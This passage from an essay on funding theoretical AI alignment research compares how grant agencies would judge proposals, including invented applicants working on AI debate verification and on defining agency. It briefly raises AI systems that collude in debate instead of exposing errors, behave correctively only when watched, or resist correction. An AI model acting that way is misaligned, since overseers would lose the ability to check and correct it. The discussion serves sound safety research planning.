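One of them builds on FairBot. The original program may search for a proof forever, so Andrew Critch, a mathematician who moved into AI safety, studied a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of it cooperate once the limit is large enough, and Levine asks how large the limit must be for a specific set of axioms. He suggests first writing a program to find the smallest workable limit for a few simple pairs of players. An NSF panel could judge this proposal. Its question is precise,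 it has an easier first step, specialists could check the answer, and a logician who had never met the applicant could review it.

Mathematicians don't fully agree about what is important either. Levine complains that they have marginalised their own subject by treating computational complexity, cryptography and statistics as other people's fields. A pure mathematics panel might likewise treat an alignment theorem as outside its field because the motivation sounded like engineering. The two fields differ partly in degree, and a funder can sort alignment proposals by how closely they resemble mathematics instead of using one procedure for all.

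Someone still has to pose the problems. In *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that MIRI had tried in the early 2010s to break alignment into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. Another objected that many such problems are ill-defined or far too hard, and that the skill is in making them tractable while keeping them relevant to AI. In the same discussion, Levine announced a public collection of problems and said that AI models had generated more than 100 pages of it. If models can supply both questions and proofs, funders mainly need to find people who can judge which questions are worth answering.

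### Does success in mathematics or physics carry over?

Yudkowsky doubts that funders can find such people by looking for geniuses. He argues that paying famous researchers from other fields $5 million each wouldn't produce great alignment work. They became famous in fields where good results are quickly recognisable, and may do less well without that feedback. They may also have chosen those fields partly because success there is easy to see. He concedes that very talented people, especially those who are young and interested and have done the reading, are more likely to contribute than someone picked at random.

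Wentworth is more hopeful. He says that physicists often see a way into problems where other people see none. He puts the skill required at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. His evidence is mostly his own experience, including a conference on alignment theory where he met many such people. Anyone who attends that conference already cares about the subject, so this doesn't show what would happen if a funder recruited physicists at large.

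The researchers who have already moved into alignment give some support to both views. Scott Garrabrant trained in combinatorics and then led MIRI's work on logical induction, which won over the machine learning researcher whose review Open Philanthropy relied on in 2017. Christiano came from theoretical computer science and led a 2017 paper on training AI from people's comparisons of its behaviour, which companies later did for chat assistants. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson spent two years at OpenAI and designed a way to hide a statistical signature in a model's text for a detector to recognise. The result is neat and possibly useful, but it was close to what he already knew how to do, and it doesn't help with a model that resists correction.

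These are well-known names, so we can't use them to judge how often a move into alignment succeeds. Nobody seems to have a list of the mathematicians who tried alignment for a year and then left. The Alignment Project could start one with its own 60 grants. In a few years, it could ask readers who didn't know the authors to compare the newcomers' best work with that of experienced safety researchers.

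Jacob Tsimerman is the most prominent mathematician to make this move, but his case is too recent to count. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) quotes a machine learning professor who compared this to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The comparison is fair only if Tsimerman's new job has little to do with proving theorems. The year before, he had co-written a paper on how AI might kill most or all of humanity. That paper is useful to a funder in a way the medal isn't, because it shows that he had thought about the problem before anyone hired him to solve it.

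How much a mathematics medal should count depends on how strongly mathematical ability is correlated with ability in alignment research. Suppose a mathematician is three standard deviations above the average applicant in mathematics. If the correlation is 0.8, the best guess is that she is 2.4 standard deviations above average in alignment. If it is 0.3, the best guess is only 0.9. An alignment researcher whose own work puts him at 1.5 is the better bet only in the second case. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is probably high for a problem like Levine's about proof lengths and lower for deciding what "agent" should mean.

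### Scoring and ranking proposals

Alignment funders could easily copy the ERC's rule that reviewers score the project before they consider the applicant. The rule suits mathematical proposals best, because reviewers can understand them without knowing who wrote them. It would stop a famous physicist's record from distracting reviewers from a plan's lack of connection to safety. It would help less with conceptual proposals, because the plan alone is weak evidence and reviewers in a small field will often guess who wrote it.

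The ERC's rules on track records would suit alignment too. Leptin explains that applicants may list preprints, software or data among their ten achievements, because some groundbreaking discoveries appear only as preprints. Alignment researchers publish much of their work on forums, and reviewers should be able to consider an important post even though it isn't in a journal.

I would change the ERC's score by having different people score the mathematics and the relevance to real systems. The funder shouldn't average the two scores, because an alignment project needs both good mathematics and some relevance. A proposal with 5 for mathematics and 1 for relevance has the same average as one with 3 for each, but the first will probably do nothing for safety. Open Philanthropy divided the questions this way when it reviewed MIRI.

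Ranking by panel requires comparable proposals and enough panelists without a stake in the outcome. A panel of logicians and complexity theorists could sensibly rank 30 mathematical proposals. If the same panel had to rank them against essays on the nature of goals, the order would mostly reflect the panelists' taste. Funders would do better to rank the conceptual proposals separately and let each panelist back one favourite, because averaging the scores would eliminate most ideas that divide the panel.

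Small panels also risk favours between colleagues. At a workshop the ERC held in 2022, some participants suggested that the agency's own scientific staff should chair panels to limit what participants called "scientific community games". Others objected that employees shouldn't influence funding decisions. An alignment funder has more reason than the ERC to try a neutral chair, because so many of its experts have worked together. The chair could be a respected theorist from outside the field who doesn't vote.

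### Long awards and residencies

Long awards to individuals work when a researcher's record predicts their future work, they have an income, and the renewal review doesn't punish ambitious failures. Few alignment theorists have the kind of record the Simons Foundation asked for. A sensible version for alignment would give a few people three years of salary and research money, plus a fourth year of pay if the funder doesn't renew. Three years is a compromise between a long award and the deadline for alignment work, and it is long enough for someone to abandon a bad idea and start again.

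Reviewers deciding on a renewal should ask what the researcher now understands and whether other people have used it. In Wentworth's story, Alice learned why her problem was hard but had nothing to show for it, so a reviewer who counted papers would favour Bob. If she had written a clear account of why each approach failed, it could have saved the next person several months, and a good reviewer would count that as a result.

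With so few awards, the funder could also gather information that a large agency can't. Leptin mentions that the main Dutch research funder has asked applicants' former team members for anonymous feedback. The ERC considered this impractical for its many hundreds of applicants, but a funder choosing five people could do it in a week.

Yudkowsky prefers to promise large sums for good work, paid once it is done. The advantage is that a finished result is easier to judge than to predict, as Yitang Zhang's case shows. But this helps only people who can afford to work unpaid until then. It also requires a funder who can recognise good alignment work, and Yudkowsky believes hardly anyone can.

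Residencies may be the best way to bring in mathematicians and physicists. The hosts can watch newcomers work for a year before offering them anything more, as the Institute for Advanced Study did with Stephen Adler and Roger Dashen before making them professors. Newcomers also learn early which of their assumptions an engineer would find absurd. This only works if experienced researchers are in the building and have time to talk. Otherwise the newcomers would be isolated, as some of the Institute's members complained they were.

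Wentworth proposes that physicists form a community mostly separate from the present alignment field, which he thinks rewards easy problems. A separate group could soon come to judge its work by its own standards, as critics say string theorists did. A mixed residency would be safer if it included a few people who think the residents' whole approach is mistaken.

### Outside audits

Of the practices alignment funders can borrow, audits of decision files depend least on the subject. The auditors need written reasons for each decision, access to rejected proposals, and no stake in the results. They can see that a funder ignored a serious mistake its reviewers found, even if they don't know which alignment theory is correct.

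The NSF's 2020 Committee of Visitors could work out the reasons for most decisions from the files alone. It found some program officers' analyses less useful because they mostly quoted the reviews without explaining the decision. An alignment funder with three staff could avoid this by writing one honest paragraph per decision, even if the reason was "we trusted her because of her earlier work". Two or three outsiders could then read 40 files every other year, half of them for rejected proposals.

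Conflicts of interest can be managed in an audit. The two people who chaired the NSF committee had ties to the mathematics institutes that the NSF funds, so they took no part in reviewing those institutes. Audits don't always fix the problems they find. The committee found that problems with the broader impacts criterion had persisted since earlier committees reported them, so a funder should publish its reply to an audit and say what it will change. Auditors will also miss the reviewers' mistaken view of an approach if they share it.

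### Two proposals at four institutions

Two invented applicants show how these procedures would treat alignment theory. Rosa is a complexity theorist and Henrik is a philosopher. Both got their doctorates eight years ago and recently received tenure, and we assume both meet every institution's residence rules.

Rosa wants to prove a theorem about verifying an AI's answers. Suppose an AI reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, too many for a person to check. A second AI does the same calculation and gets a different answer. A judge asks both for their results at the halfway point. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The judge keeps halving the disputed part in this way, and after about 20 rounds only one step is left to check. Computer scientists already understand this case. Rosa wants a version for arguments whose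 steps require human judgement, where the judge sometimes makes mistakes.

Henrik wants to explain what makes a system an agent with goals. He starts from Levine's example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. A true agent whose goal was a warm room would adjust. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, one can recover an accurate model of cause and effect from the choices of an agent that copes well with many changes like this rewiring. But their method requires knowing the agent's goal in advance.

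Henrik is interested in cases where nobody knows it. The same behaviour can then fit many combinations of belief and goal. An AI that leaves its off switch alone may have the goal of accepting correction, or it may have the goal of staying on and believe that people are watching. We can't tell which from its behaviour without further assumptions, and Henrik hopes to find out which ones are reasonable. He doesn't know whether he will end up with a theorem, a definition or an explanation of why the question is confused.

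| Institution | Rosa's theorem | Henrik's account of agency |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Probably passes | Probably stalls |
| ERC | Good chance | Outside chance, with an enthusiastic reviewer |
| Simons Foundation, under its closed program | Nobody reads the proposal; her past work decides | No suitable field for a nomination |
| Institute for Advanced Study | Good chance | Stalls unless a professor takes an interest |

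At the NSF, a panel of theorists could judge Rosa's method and partial results. She could cite AI safety as a benefit to society, and the panel would probably accept this without much discussion. Henrik's proposal, like Williams's unsuccessful one from 2018, would have a large goal and few intermediate results. A program officer might like it but would struggle to find two reviewers who agreed on what would count as a good answer.

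The ERC would be Henrik's best chance, since its reviewers ask about ambition before they see the detailed methods. One high mark could be enough to get his proposal discussed, and he could answer the obvious objections in an interview. But he would first have to choose between the computing panels and those that cover the mind, and either might think his proposal belonged in the other. Rosa's problem would be that the ERC judges only excellence, so she would do better to propose a deeper theorem with less realistic assumptions if she had one.

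The Simons Foundation would have judged Rosa on her last five years of theorems and left her free to drop this problem as soon as she won. That could be a good way to support a theorist, but it wouldn't be a decision to fund alignment research. At the Institute for Advanced Study, Rosa could talk to Avi Wigderson, a professor who helped develop the theory of interactive proofs. Henrik might gain more than Rosa from a year of hard questions, but he would need someone there who wanted to ask them.

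Every procedure could misjudge Rosa's proposal in the same way, because her proof could be correct even if its assumptions don't hold. Suppose her theorem assumes that different judges make mistakes independently. If each judge gets a disputed step wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five will get it wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But if the step contains a trick that fools the judges in the same way, the majority's error rate may stay close to 10%. The two AIs might also cooperate instead of exposing each other's errors, a possibility that the FairBot theorem makes harder to dismiss.

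An alignment funder could catch the problem with judges by showing Rosa's assumptions to someone who has run experiments on how people check an AI's work. That might take an hour, and it could improve the theorem before she starts to prove it. The funder should then leave her alone for three years, as a mathematics funder would.

Henrik needs a smaller grant first, perhaps enough to free him from teaching for a year, and a critic who will read his drafts. When the grant ends, the funder could ask several people who have never met him to apply his definition to the same ten systems, from a thermostat to a current AI agent. If they disagreed about most of the ten, the definition wouldn't be ready. Agreement would show that the definition was clear, but not that it was useful. To test that, an experimenter would have to turn it into a measurement and see whether it predicted what a system did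 after someone changed its surroundings.
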